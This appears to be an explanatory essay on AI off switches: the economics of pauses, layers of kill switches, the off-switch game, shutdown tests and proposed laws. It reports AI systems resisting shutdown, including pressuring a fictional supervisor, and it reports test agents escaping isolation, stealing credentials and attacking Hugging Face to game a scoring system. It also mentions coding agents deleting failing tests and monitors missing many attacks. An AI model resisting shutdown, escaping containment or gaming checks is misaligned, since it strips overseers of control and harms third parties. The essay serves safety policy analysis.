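A switch that works only half the time raises the threshold to about 2%, hardly better than no switch. A switch that fails one time in ten lowers the threshold by almost half compared with a perfectly reliable one. Occasional failures matter this much because the robot does ten times as much damage when the switch fails. A maker's thousand successful presses in ordinary conditions are weak evidence of this failure rate, so evidence about how off switches perform on capable, misbehaving systems is more valuable than evidence that they exist.

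### What a pause is worth

The city could also wait. Suppose the robot has no off switch, the chance of harm is 5%, and a pause would reduce the benefit by a tenth but reveal whether the robot is safe. After the pause, the city would allow a safe robot and ban a harmful one.

| Decision when *p* is 5% | If the robot is safe | If the robot is harmful | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow it now | 10 | −990 | −40 |
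| Ban it for good | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pause, learn the truth, then decide | 9 | 0 | 8.55 |
| Pause, learn nothing, then allow it | 9 | −990 | −40.95 |

On these figures, the informative pause is better than allowing the robot at once whenever the chance of harm is above about 0.1%, and better than a permanent ban unless the robot is certain to be harmful.

All of this advantage comes from what the city learns during the pause. If it learns nothing, the chance of harm is still 5% at the end, and the best choice is still a ban, worth 0, which the city could have chosen at the start. A pause that yields no information can also make things worse. At a 0.5% chance of harm, allowing the robot now is worth 5, but allowing it after such a pause is worth only about 4.

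Real tests fall between these extremes. Suppose they never flag a safe robot as harmful but sometimes miss a harmful one. If they catch 90% of harmful robots, a pause at *p* = 5% is worth 3.6. If they catch only 80%, a robot that passes still has about a 1% chance of being harmful, which is slightly too high to allow. The city would then ban the robot whatever the result, so the pause would be worth nothing. The city should allow a robot that passes only if the tests catch at least about 83% of harmful ones. Anyone who proposes a moratorium should therefore say what people will learn during it, and how reliably.

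A good off switch makes the pause less valuable. If the switch always prevents 90% of the harm, allowing the robot at once is worth 4.55 to the city, and waiting adds only 4, compared with 48.55 without a switch.

### Choices that cannot be undone

Economists first worked out the value of waiting by studying decisions about land. In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered whether to develop a natural area when nobody knows how much people will value it later. If planners leave a valley alone this year, they can still flood it next year, but they cannot restore it once it is flooded. Arrow and Fisher showed that preserving the valley therefore has an extra value, even for a planner who is indifferent to risk, because it lets people use whatever they learn in the meantime. In the same year Claude Henry similarly showed that a planner who treats the average outcome as certain will choose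 the irreversible option too often.

The Arrow–Fisher and Henry argument favours going slower if the decision is hard to reverse, useful information is on its way, and that information will arrive whether or not anyone goes ahead. The city's informative pause meets all three conditions, the first because the loss of 990 cannot be recovered. For advanced AI, a delay may also be hard to reverse, for example if a rival country uses the delay to take a lasting lead. The argument then applies to both options, and the planner has to compare which later choices each would rule out.

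Christian Gollier, Bruno Jullien and Nicolas Treich found in 2000 that the prospect of better science does not always justify more caution now. In their model, people consume something that may do damage as it accumulates, like a pollutant. Expecting to learn more later gives them a reason to consume less now and keep their options open, but they will also be able to adjust if the news is bad, which is a reason to consume more now. The first reason is stronger exactly when people's "prudence", which measures how much they save against an uncertain future, is at least twice their aversion to risk.

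In a standard version of the model, that condition holds only if people's relative risk aversion is at most one. At exactly one, a 10% rise in consumption is worth as much to a rich person as to a poor one. Many economists think the true figure is higher. If they are right, the prospect of better science would justify less caution today. So the common argument that we should hold back because we will know more later is incomplete. It is most convincing when the harm cannot be undone or adjusted for afterwards, as with extinction.

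### Acemoglu and Lensman's slow road to AI

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, applied this reasoning to technologies such as generative AI. In their model, an economy has many sectors, and each can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have disastrous uses, and if it does, some sectors will be unable to switch back. Nobody knows whether a disaster will happen, but each year without one makes it less likely.

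A sector should switch once its immediate gain exceeds the expected loss from getting stuck, which is *μλη* times the cost of being stuck. *μ* is the current estimate of the chance that a disaster will ever come, *λ* is the yearly rate at which it would arrive if it is coming, and *η* is the chance that the sector cannot switch back. Early on, only the sectors with the least to lose should switch. The others follow as *μ* falls, slowly at first and then faster.

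In their illustration, the chance of a disaster starts at 20%, and if a disaster is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. Half of the sectors that adopt cannot switch back, and the damage is one to five times what a sector produces. If the new technology grows 0.6 percentage points a year faster than the old one, full adoption should take about 40 years. By then the estimated chance of a disaster has fallen to about 3%. If the new technology grows 1.8 points faster, full adoption should take almost 60 years.

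In the model, a technology that improves faster should spread more slowly, for two reasons. Damage grows with the technology's abilities, so a system that improves faster also becomes dangerous faster. And when future gains are growing quickly, a short delay sacrifices little by comparison. This result holds only if the damage is larger than what the technology produces. Acemoglu and Lensman found that when the damage is smaller, faster growth justifies faster adoption, although a gradual start is still best.

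Companies left alone would adopt the new technology too quickly, because they bear only part of the damage. The two economists suggest taxing it more heavily in sectors where others would bear more of the harm. A simpler policy would keep it out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk is low enough. That resembles a moratorium with a condition for lifting it, and the rest of the economy could still adopt the technology.

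The figures of 40 and 60 years come from guesses about the size of the damage and the chance of getting stuck, so they are not forecasts. Acemoglu and Lensman urge caution in interpreting their conclusions. Their most doubtful assumption is that people learn about the danger at the same speed however little they use the technology. They defend it on the grounds that people can gradually recognise many misuses without widespread adoption. If the assumption is wrong, slowing adoption also slows the learning that was supposed to justify it.

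### Learning by use

The economist Joshua Gans replaced that assumption in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024). In his model, people discover harms by using AI, and wider use in the first of two periods makes discovery more likely. He compared this with learning in a laboratory, which does not depend on use. An optimist, in his terms, would adopt AI even if nobody could learn more about it, and a pessimist would not. The table summarises how the prospect of learning should change adoption in the first period.

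| How people learn | If they can reverse adoption | If they cannot reverse adoption |
|---|---|---|
| From use | Adopt faster | Optimists adopt more slowly; pessimists may adopt faster |
| In the laboratory | No change | Optimists adopt more slowly; pessimists make no change |

The case for delay is therefore weakest when people learn from use and can reverse their decision. An off switch helps make the decision reversible, so the case for early use is stronger for robots that have one. Gans gives examples of harms that a laboratory might miss. A new social media algorithm, for instance, may look harmless in a short test but change how millions of people behave once everyone uses it.

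Being able to learn from use roughly doubles the chance of harm the city should accept from its robot. Suppose a safe robot would bring a benefit of 10 in each of two years, while a harmful one would do 990 of damage in the first year and then be withdrawn. If *p* is the chance that the robot is harmful, the expected value of trying it is 20(1 − *p*) − 990*p*, which is above zero if *p* is below about 2%. Without the chance to learn, the threshold would still be 1%. A city that put the chance of harm at 1.5% should therefore try a robot it would otherwise ban. At 5% it should not, because the expected damage would exceed the expected benefit.

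A small trial can reveal a system's dangers with much less harm than a full release. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) propose that a regulator first decide whether a new AI system may be released directly to the public or must be tested on a limited number of users. The regulator would then use any test results to approve or withdraw the system. They cite Anthropic's restricted release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026 as a similar but voluntary step. They prefer this procedure to a tax on expected harm because developers may be more optimistic than the public, and a regulator cannot observe developers' beliefs.

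*Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) recommends combining a tax with a firm limit on how widely a company may deploy its technology. The limit guards against expanding too soon in response to mildly encouraging results, and the regulator can adjust it as evidence about safety comes in.

Suppose the city tries its robot in 1% of homes during the pause, and the trial reveals whether the robot is harmful. If it is, the city loses about 10 instead of 990. At a 5% chance of harm, the trial is worth about 8.1, nearly as much as learning the same thing in a laboratory at no risk. A small trial limits the loss from burns and falls, because a robot in 1% of homes does about 1% of the damage. But a machine that could do all its damage from a single home or data centre could cause the full loss of 990 during the trial, so the city would have to learn what it can without switching the machine on.

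## Whether a capable AI system can be switched off

A robot arm has one power supply, so one button can stop it. A large AI model is a set of files holding the numbers it learned in training, and its developer runs many copies in several data centres. Other firms connect their own products to the model, so a bank's help desk and a hospital's note-taking software may both depend on it. Some developers also publish the files, so anyone can run the model on their own computers. Switching off a model could therefore mean ending one conversation, cutting off one customer, shutting down every copy the developer runs, or finding and stopping every copy in the world.

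In Hall's *What even is an AI kill switch?*, a Scientific American article from September 2026, Michael Vermeer of the research organisation RAND called cutting off an AI system locally "technically trivial", since someone can unplug a cable. He said doing the same worldwide would be "an almost impossible thing to do".

### Where people can interrupt a system

In *AI Kill Switches*, Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji (November 2026) of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) described interventions at several levels, from chips and data centres to networks and software. The owner at each level has the technical power to carry out a shutdown, and may be neither the model's developer nor the firm using it. An intervention at any level can be narrow or broad. For example, a network operator can block one address or thousands, and the broader block will disrupt more bystanders.

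A Brown University report, *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* by Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), ranks similar measures, with the electricity grid as the last resort. The table combines the two analyses. Its speeds are rough estimates and assume that the owner wants to act.

| What people cut | Who holds the switch | How fast it acts | What else it stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| One account or its passwords | The developer, or the firm running the system | Almost at once | Little beyond that customer's work |
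| All access to a hosted model | The developer | Within hours | Every product that depends on the model |
| Network connections | Internet carriers, cloud firms and data centres | Quickly for one address, slowly for every route | Other services on the same connections |
| A data centre | Its operator | Within minutes | The work of every other customer there |
| Chips | Their owner; nobody yet has a general remote switch | At once for one chip | Other programs on the same chips |
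| Grid power | The utility or grid operator | Only after backup power runs out | The whole site, and perhaps its neighbours |

The narrowest switches are already on sale. The software company MuleSoft sells an "Agent Kill Switch" for AI agents, which are models that carry out multi-step tasks using software tools. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), an operator can use it to halt a single request, one agent or a company's entire account, and it blocks the passwords and other credentials the agent needs. Using it disrupts little else. But an operator can only block credentials it knows about, and Colgan and colleagues point out that agents in tests have already obtained credentials their operators didn't know about.

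Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it received an order at 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June 2026 to stop all foreign nationals from using two of its models. It disabled both models for everyone to be sure of complying. Seven hours after the order arrived, Moon (2026) reported in *Anthropic blocks all customers' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that access was gone. Anthropic presumably spent some of that time reading the order and deciding how to respond, so the technical step may have been quicker. Its other models kept working, which would have reduced the disruption for customers who could switch to them. In *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, McEachran (2026) advised organisations to plan for shutdowns that could disrupt their daily work.

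Cutting a system off from the internet is harder, because many private firms carry a data centre's traffic and leaving one route open can defeat the attempt. Cutting the electricity from outside may not work at all. Colgan and colleagues cite two recent events in which data centres lost their grid connection and kept running on backup power. Operators install generators and batteries to keep services such as hospital records available during a power cut, and the same equipment would keep a dangerous system running. The operator inside the building is best placed to stop the system, if that person can be reached and agrees to do it.

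Chips could in theory have their own off switches. Mark Nitzberg, who directs a centre for AI safety research at the University of California, Berkeley, suggested to Hall that each data-centre chip should need an authorised message, perhaps once a minute, to keep running. A robot arm's emergency-stop circuit works similarly, in that cutting the cable halts the arm. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed a similar "operating license" for chips in 2024, and *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists chip kill switches among the controls governments could put in place at data centres.

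Versions of this technology exist, but Axios reported that they would need stronger protection against sophisticated attacks, and that countries would have to work together to put them in every advanced chip. Such a switch would also tempt attackers, since anyone who could block the messages could shut down a hospital's computers. The draft US Chip Security Act avoids mandatory kill switches and prohibits features that could disable a chip without due process, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*.

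### The off-switch game

So far the switch has been out of the AI system's reach. A capable system might reach some switches, and it could then have a reason to disable them, because a system with almost any objective is less likely to achieve it after someone turns it off. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell put it, "You can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." The system wouldn't need fear or a survival instinct to have this reason.

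Russell and three colleagues studied this incentive with a simple model. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, imagined a robot that wants to do whatever is best for a person but is unsure what that is. It is considering an action worth *U* to the person. *U* may be positive or negative, and the person knows which. The robot can act at once and bypass the person, propose the action and wait, or switch itself off. The payoffs are the same for both of them:

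| The robot's choice | The person lets it go ahead | The person switches it off |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | *U* | *U* |
| Propose the action and wait | *U* | 0 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the robot thinks there is a 60% chance that the action is worth +10 and a 40% chance that it is worth −10. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the robot waits, a person who always decides correctly will allow the good action and stop the bad one, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. Leaving the switch alone is therefore worth 4 more to the robot than acting at once, because it learns from the person's decision whether the action is good.

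The gain from waiting shrinks as the robot becomes more confident that the action is good. If it is 99% sure, acting is worth 9.8 and waiting is worth 9.9. If it is completely sure, the two are equal and it has no reason to preserve the switch.

The gain from waiting also shrinks if the person makes mistakes. Suppose the person decides wrongly with probability *e*, whether the action is good or bad, and the robot is sure to degree *p* (at least 50%) that it is good. Waiting is then worth 10(*p* − *e*) and acting is worth 10(2*p* − 1). Waiting is better only if *e* is less than 1 − *p*, that is, if the person is less likely to be wrong than the robot. A robot that is 60% sure should therefore wait for a person who errs less than 40% of the time, while one that is 99% sure should act without waiting if the person errs more than 1% of the time.

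Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a more realistic pattern of errors, in which people seldom go wrong when a lot is at stake. They assumed that the robot's beliefs about *U* follow a normal distribution with mean *μ* and variance *σ*², and showed that its gain from waiting is

*σ*² × *S* − |*μ*| × *C*.

*S* measures how strongly the person's decision depends on the action's true value, and *C* is the chance that the person overrules the robot's best guess. So a robot gains most from an off switch when it is very uncertain about the action's value and the person responds sensibly. If the person presses the switch at random, *S* is zero and the robot gains nothing from it.

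Sometimes a machine ought to ignore its off switch. For example, it would be irresponsible to let a toddler switch off the driverless car taking them to preschool. The danger is that a machine might wrongly treat competent adults the same way. Designers cannot prevent this simply by making every machine very uncertain, because a machine with too little confidence is less useful. It loses more usefulness when it has more actions to choose from, so the problem is likely to be worse for a capable system.

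Later work relaxed some of the assumptions. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) covers any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) allows for partial information, since a robot that sees facts hidden from the person may think a reasonable decision is wrong.

A less defensible assumption in the original game is that the robot can learn what the person wants only from whether they press the switch. If it could find out in some other way, it might disable the switch, look for the answer and then decide for itself. Current models learn about human wishes from enormous amounts of text and feedback, so the game is more useful as advice to designers than as a prediction of how these models will behave.

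*Safely interruptible agents* (2016), by Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong, examines what a machine learns from being stopped during training. If people keep fetching a robot indoors when it rains, it may learn that outdoor work is less rewarding. The paper shows that with some learning methods, the robot learns the same behaviour as if nobody had interfered, as long as the interruptions are not too frequent. Training with these methods does not teach the robot to avoid the switch, but a robot that can plan ahead might still work out that a shutdown would stop it from finishing its task.

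### What tests of shutdown found

Researchers have since tested whether real models stop when told to. The best-known result from 2025 came from Anthropic, whose Claude 4 model tried to pressure a fictional supervisor into cancelling its shutdown. In a more systematic study, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models a list of mathematics problems and warned them partway through that they would be shut down if they continued. They counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems.

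*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) reviews the results. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. These rates are less alarming than they look, because the models had an explicit instruction to do the problems and no indication that a shutdown mattered more. When the experimenters also told them to comply with shutdown, resistance fell sharply in two of the three.

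| Instruction about shutdown | GPT-5 | o3 | Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88–95% | 88–95% | 88–95% |
| Comply with it | 0% | 2% | 72% |
| Comply, even if this interrupts the task | – | – | 67% |
| Put it above every other instruction | – | – | 2% |

Researchers at Google DeepMind then clarified the strongest instruction further by telling three leading models exactly how to let the shutdown happen, and the models stopped resisting. They also did not resist when told that the purpose of the shutdown was to wipe them and replace them with a more capable system, which is hard to reconcile with a drive for self-preservation.

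Thorstad, a philosopher, thinks these results are poor evidence that future systems will resist shutdown when they are about to cause a catastrophe. The test involved no serious harm and covered only one kind of task. Most of the persistent resistance came from one model, and clearer instructions removed it. He adds that a catastrophe would interfere with many of the goals a system might have, so a system about to cause one would have less reason to resist shutdown.

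He is probably right that the high rates reflect confusing instructions more than a wish to survive. But his point about catastrophes helps only if the system detects that it is about to cause one. A small rate of resistance is still a problem for anyone running many copies, since a 2% rate among 1,000 agents would leave 20 working after an order to stop. As with a robot's emergency stop, the switch should not depend on the software it has to stop, so an operator should be able to cut off the computers running a model whether or not the model complies.

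The models in these tests are also more than a year old, and more recent evidence comes from an accident.

### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models. The models were supposed to stay inside isolated environments, but they got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reported that METR and Redwood Research, which investigated at OpenAI's request, counted about 1,200 agents that had communicated without permission, about 700 of which joined the attack. The agents were mostly trying to learn how the test was scored so they could fool the scoring system.

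OpenAI had several chances to stop them. Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported the decision of 27 June.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using a forbidden message board and finds cases of forbidden internet access |
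| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert; on-call staff decide not to stop the evaluation |
| 5–8 July | After an outage, staff repair the affected service and resume evaluations; agents get back onto the internet |
| 9–13 July | Agents attack Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion |
| 19 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to start stopping the evaluation |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack |

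OpenAI already had an off switch because it could end the evaluation. If staff had done so on 27 June and not restarted it until they understood the problem, they would probably have prevented the attack, which began 12 days later. A brief pause would have achieved much less, because the benefit of any pause depends on what people learn before they restart. In early July, staff repaired the damaged service and resumed testing before their security leaders understood that the agents were communicating, and the agents soon found another way out.

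By 19 July, switching the agents off could only prevent further harm. The attack on Hugging Face had ended six days earlier, and nobody could get back the data the agents had taken. Stopping the agents also did not remove what they had left behind. Axios reported that on the same day, a model in a separate test found security keys left by earlier agents and used them to gain administrator access. To end an incident like this, staff have to stop the agents, change the stolen passwords and clean the affected machines.

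Hugging Face, the victim, detected the intrusion before OpenAI did. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that staff closed the security holes, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. They could expel the agents from their own systems but could not switch them off. They also did not know whose agents they were, so they did not know whom to ask to stop them. According to Forlini, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as an ordinary customer, to ask whether the attack had affected its data. The campaign group ControlAI warns in *An AI 'Kill Switch'* that someone who spots a dangerous fault in another company's AI may need hours or days to reach the right people and persuade them to stop it.

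The agents also obtained administrator access to part of OpenAI's own infrastructure and could read credentials for its security monitoring tool. They seem to have been trying to get a better test score, not to avoid shutdown. But that access would have been very useful to a system trying to avoid shutdown, so the tools for detecting and stopping agents should run on machines the agents cannot reach.

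### Detection as the slowest step

OpenAI has since tried to shorten the delay. It now uses AI to monitor the written reasoning of its more capable models in training runs and evaluations where they can use tools, and severe alerts go to staff immediately. Staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI says this monitoring would have raised the alarm more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. It also says it wants severe problems to eventually trigger a shutdown with no human involved.

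A warning of more than a day would have left plenty of time to act. But OpenAI made that estimate after using what it learned from this incident to improve its monitor, so the next incident may be harder to spot. Agents can also do a lot in thirty minutes. Fortune (2026) reported that the agents took 17,600 actions during the attack on Hugging Face, an average of more than 70 every half hour over five days. Most of the actions failed, but a person watching would have struggled to keep up. An automatic shutdown is like the sensor that stops a robot arm when someone steps too close.

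An off switch triggered by monitoring works only if the monitor detects the problem, and Anthropic's results suggest that monitors can miss a lot. The company tested its monitoring system on 40 simulated attacks, running each one ten times. According to Axios, the system missed half of the attacks all ten times and caught only eight every time. Anthropic designed the attacks specially for the test, so the results do not show how often real misbehaviour would escape notice.

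A company may also hesitate to use a switch that works. Vermeer told Hall that the incentives to use one are "just not aligned", because a shutdown costs a company money and gives its competitors an advantage. An automatic shutdown rule removes some of the temptation to leave the switch unused. Such a rule is easiest to adopt for internal tests, where a false alarm wastes a few hours of computing. If a false alarm shut down a model that thousands of businesses use, the company would have a strong reason to make its monitor less sensitive.

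### Copies that nobody can recall

Today, people can most reliably stop models that run only on their developer's computers. The developer can disable them within hours, as Anthropic did, provided somebody notices the problem and decides to act. Internal evaluations are even easier to stop because no customer depends on them.

Control is weaker when a developer lets another firm run the model. Colgan and colleagues describe a mid-sized company that licenses a model, trains it further and runs it in a rented data centre. The developer may have no way to stop that version, so the company or the data centre would have to do it. Sites that run models are hard to track because running a model takes far less computing power than training one, so many more sites can do it. If a system can set itself up elsewhere faster than people can detect it and order a shutdown, switching off its computers probably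 won't stop it.

No single switch can turn off every copy of an openly released model. Its developer can delete the original files and close its own service, but people who have downloaded the model can still use it, retrain it and pass it on. Authorities can stop a copy if they find the computer it runs on, but to stop the model entirely they would have to find every copy, including those in other countries and on machines with no internet connection. Remote switches in chips might one day help with the largest data centres, but they would not affect the chips people already own.

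The same independence can be valuable. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the July attack with commercial models, the models' safeguards blocked the work because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. Its staff instead ran GLM-5.2, an openly released model, on their own computers. No supplier could cut off their access during the emergency, and the analysis did not send the stolen credentials in the attack records outside the company. A ban on open release would have left them without that model.

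OpenAI expects many other models, including open ones, to match the abilities of its July agents soon. A regulator can allow the release of a hosted model on condition that the developer can stop it later. That condition cannot work for an open model, because publishing the files cannot be undone, just as flooding the valley in Arrow and Fisher's example cannot. Any test of whether an open model is safe to release therefore has to come before the first download.

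## Who may order an AI system to be shut down

A company that hosts its own AI model can usually shut it down, but the company may not notice the danger in time or may not want to lose business. Some legislators would therefore require developers to keep a working off switch, and others would also let officials order developers to use it.

### The shutdown clause in SB 1047

In August 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill on AI models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost over $100 million. Before starting to train such a model, developers would have been required to be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown", which meant stopping the training and every copy they controlled. Legislators excluded copies on other people's computers after developers of open models objected that they could not recall files they had published. Operators of large computing clusters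 would also have needed to be able to shut down the machines their customers rented.

The decision to use the switch would have stayed mostly with the developer. It would have had to specify in writing, in advance, when it would shut a model down, and to consider whether doing so might disrupt critical infrastructure. Officials would have had no emergency power, although the attorney general could have sued over violations.

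Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. His veto message was mainly about which models the bill covered, not about the shutdown switch. He argued that a small, specialised model could be as dangerous as a large one, so a law based on size and cost might give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a model was used in a risky setting and would have applied strict standards to even a large model's most basic functions. He wanted rules based on evidence of what AI systems can do.

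The point about small models supports covering more of them, not dropping the switch requirement. The complaint about basic functions is stronger against expensive testing than against a shutdown capability, which costs little if the developer hosts the model. In September 2026, after a series of incidents with rogue AI, Newsom ordered state agencies to draft new safety rules. Kuang (2026) reported in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* that the order revived the idea of a shutdown switch, which Newsom had vetoed.

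### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917) would let the U.S. Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the director of the department's cybersecurity agency, order an AI system to be shut down. Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the bill in the House on 23 July 2026.

The Act covers an AI system if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices. It covers the company running the system if the company also offers it to others, for example as a hosted service, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. A developer that only publishes a model's files would probably not be covered. The developer of a new model might not be covered either, if revenue from its older models doesn't count, even though people know least about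 how new models behave. The Secretary could close both gaps, because the Act requires annual updates to the definitions.

A covered company would have to be able to do four things:

- stop the system from producing output
- cut off users' access to it
- suspend a particular account, user or pattern of use
- shut the system down

When writing the detailed rules, the Secretary must also consider requiring milder measures. A company might need to be able to slow the system, reduce its computing power or disable one of its abilities. It might also have to move the work that depends on the system to a backup or an earlier version.

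The Secretary could issue an order only after determining, in consultation with the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, that a "covered incident" has occurred. The Act recognises four kinds of incident and excludes anything that happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing".

| Covered incident | Must there be harm? |
|---|---|
| The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down | No |
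| It conceals an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism | No |
| It pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend ("loss of control") | No |
| It does something unintended that causes deaths or economic damage | Yes: at least 10 deaths or $100 million |

An order could require anything from suspending one account to shutting down the whole system. The company would have to preserve the model's files and records, warn its customers where practicable, and confirm that it had complied. The department would have to verify this compliance. The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force during the review. If the Secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days.

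Fines would reach $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions, such as by defying an order. A company that barely meets the revenue test earns about $1.4 million a day from its system, so the higher fine would ruin it. A company that earns $50 billion a year takes in about $137 million a day, so it could pay the same fine with about 15% of its revenue and keep disobeying. The Secretary could also ask the Attorney General to sue, and even a very rich company would find a court order hard to ignore.

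### A duty before harm, an order after an incident

The duty to keep a switch is the easier half to defend as a precaution. It applies before anyone is hurt, whether or not the model has shown signs of danger, and it forbids nothing. It also requires little of companies that host their own models. But the Act doesn't require regular tests of the switch, and audits happen only after an order. A company that never tested its switch would know little about whether it works.

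The Secretary can issue orders only after an incident has occurred, whereas the precautionary principle calls for action once there is a threat. But the power is more cautious than it first appears, because three of the four kinds of incident need no victim. If an AI agent in an insurance office keeps processing claims after someone tells it to stop, the Secretary could act even if every claim was correct. That is reasonable, because a system that evades shutdown over something trivial may do so again when it matters.

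The definition of loss of control is much looser. A coding agent that deletes a failing test instead of fixing the program is pursuing a goal its developer didn't intend, and coding agents have done this for years, so the Secretary would usually have an incident to cite. An order must be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy of such incident". A deleted test could hardly justify a full shutdown under that requirement, but much would depend on how strictly a court read it.

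Some supporters describe a broader power than the Act contains. In a press release from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026), Brad Carson of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation praised the Act for letting the government intervene when a deployed system "poses a credible risk of catastrophic harm". In the Act's text, credible risk matters only to the rules on what companies must be able to do. Officials would have to find a covered incident before they could order anyone to stop a model, even if they had good evidence that it was about to attack the electricity grid.

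### Whether the Act would have covered the 2026 cases

Lieu's office said the Act addresses the problems behind two events that summer: the Commerce Department's order of 12 June, which led Anthropic to disable two models, and the July break-in at Hugging Face by agents that OpenAI was testing. The Secretary probably could not have issued an order under the Act in either case.

According to Lieu's office, the Commerce Department acted in June because Anthropic's models were so good at hacking. The Act does not count an ability as an incident, so the Secretary would have had no grounds for an order under it unless one of the models had also hidden something, resisted shutdown or pursued a goal of its own.

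Whether the Act covers the July case depends on the exclusion for testing. The Act defines red-teaming as adversarial testing "in a controlled environment". A government lawyer could argue that the environment was no longer controlled once the agents got onto the internet, and that nobody was running a structured test on Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI's lawyer could answer that the whole episode arose from a structured test, a term the Act does not define. The government's reading fits the law's purpose better, but a company facing an order could plausibly dispute it.

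A second obstacle is that the Act covers systems offered to third parties, while the breach involved a model that OpenAI had not released (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill*, 2026). Often only a company's own staff can use its most capable model, so this gap may matter more than the exclusion.

The bill's timing may explain both problems. Rozen (2026) noted in *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers* that the sponsors announced the bill days after OpenAI disclosed what its agents had done. But the copy on Lieu's website is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face announced the intrusion. The drafters seem to have had misbehaving products in mind, and reasonably didn't want to punish companies for finding faults in the laboratory. They could keep that protection and still cover escapes by limiting the exclusion to conduct that stays inside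 the test and extending the Act to models that companies use only internally.

At the end of November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected to their fourth-highest post, wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended in early January.

### California's recommendations and Britain's refusal

Newsom's September order led to a report from California's Government Operations Agency, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, which drew on advice from four outside experts. The Governor of California's 18 November announcement, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), summarised the report's main proposals. Companies would need verified plans for shutting down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. Independent testers would examine models during training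 and development as well as after release, so oversight would cover the unreleased systems that the federal bill leaves out. The state could also cap the use of AI to design more powerful AI.

Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026) reported that the state's shutdown power would apply when companies refuse to contain a system themselves. This condition makes the state a last resort and lowers the risk of needless orders. The power would not have helped much in July, when OpenAI failed to understand what was happening rather than refusing to act.

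Faster reporting might have helped more. The federal bill gives companies 15 days to report an incident, as California's current law does, while the new recommendations would allow 48 hours. If OpenAI had treated its 27 June security alert as a reportable incident, the 48-hour deadline would have fallen ten days before the attack on Hugging Face began, and the 15-day deadline on the attack's fourth day. But on-call staff chose not to stop the evaluation, so they might not have reported the alert under either rule.

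Unlike the federal bill, the recommendations would also require developers to demonstrate that they can shut a model down in an emergency. The recommendations need legislation to take effect. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to move quickly to put "real shutdown authority into law", and legislators can introduce bills from 7 December. In Newsroom America's *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (2026), Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, praised the report's detailed guidance on shutdown powers.

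A proposed California ballot initiative would allow earlier action. According to the California Legislative Analyst's Office, a new commission could issue emergency orders "to address imminent catastrophic harm" before any incident occurs. In limited circumstances, the commission could also delay a company's plans to expand what its AI can do. But someone would have to judge what is imminent. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* raised this objection to three shutdown proposals in California and Congress, none of which had become law by 23 November.

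Congress might also restrict what California can do. The FRONTIER Act, a rival House bill, would bar states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in areas that include incident reporting, which could block the 48-hour rule. One of its sponsors published an outline in November that would let stricter state laws stand. In the Senate, Mark Warner's Secure AI Development Act would replace companies' voluntary arrangements for government access with a mandatory review by the National Security Agency, backed by penalties, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026).

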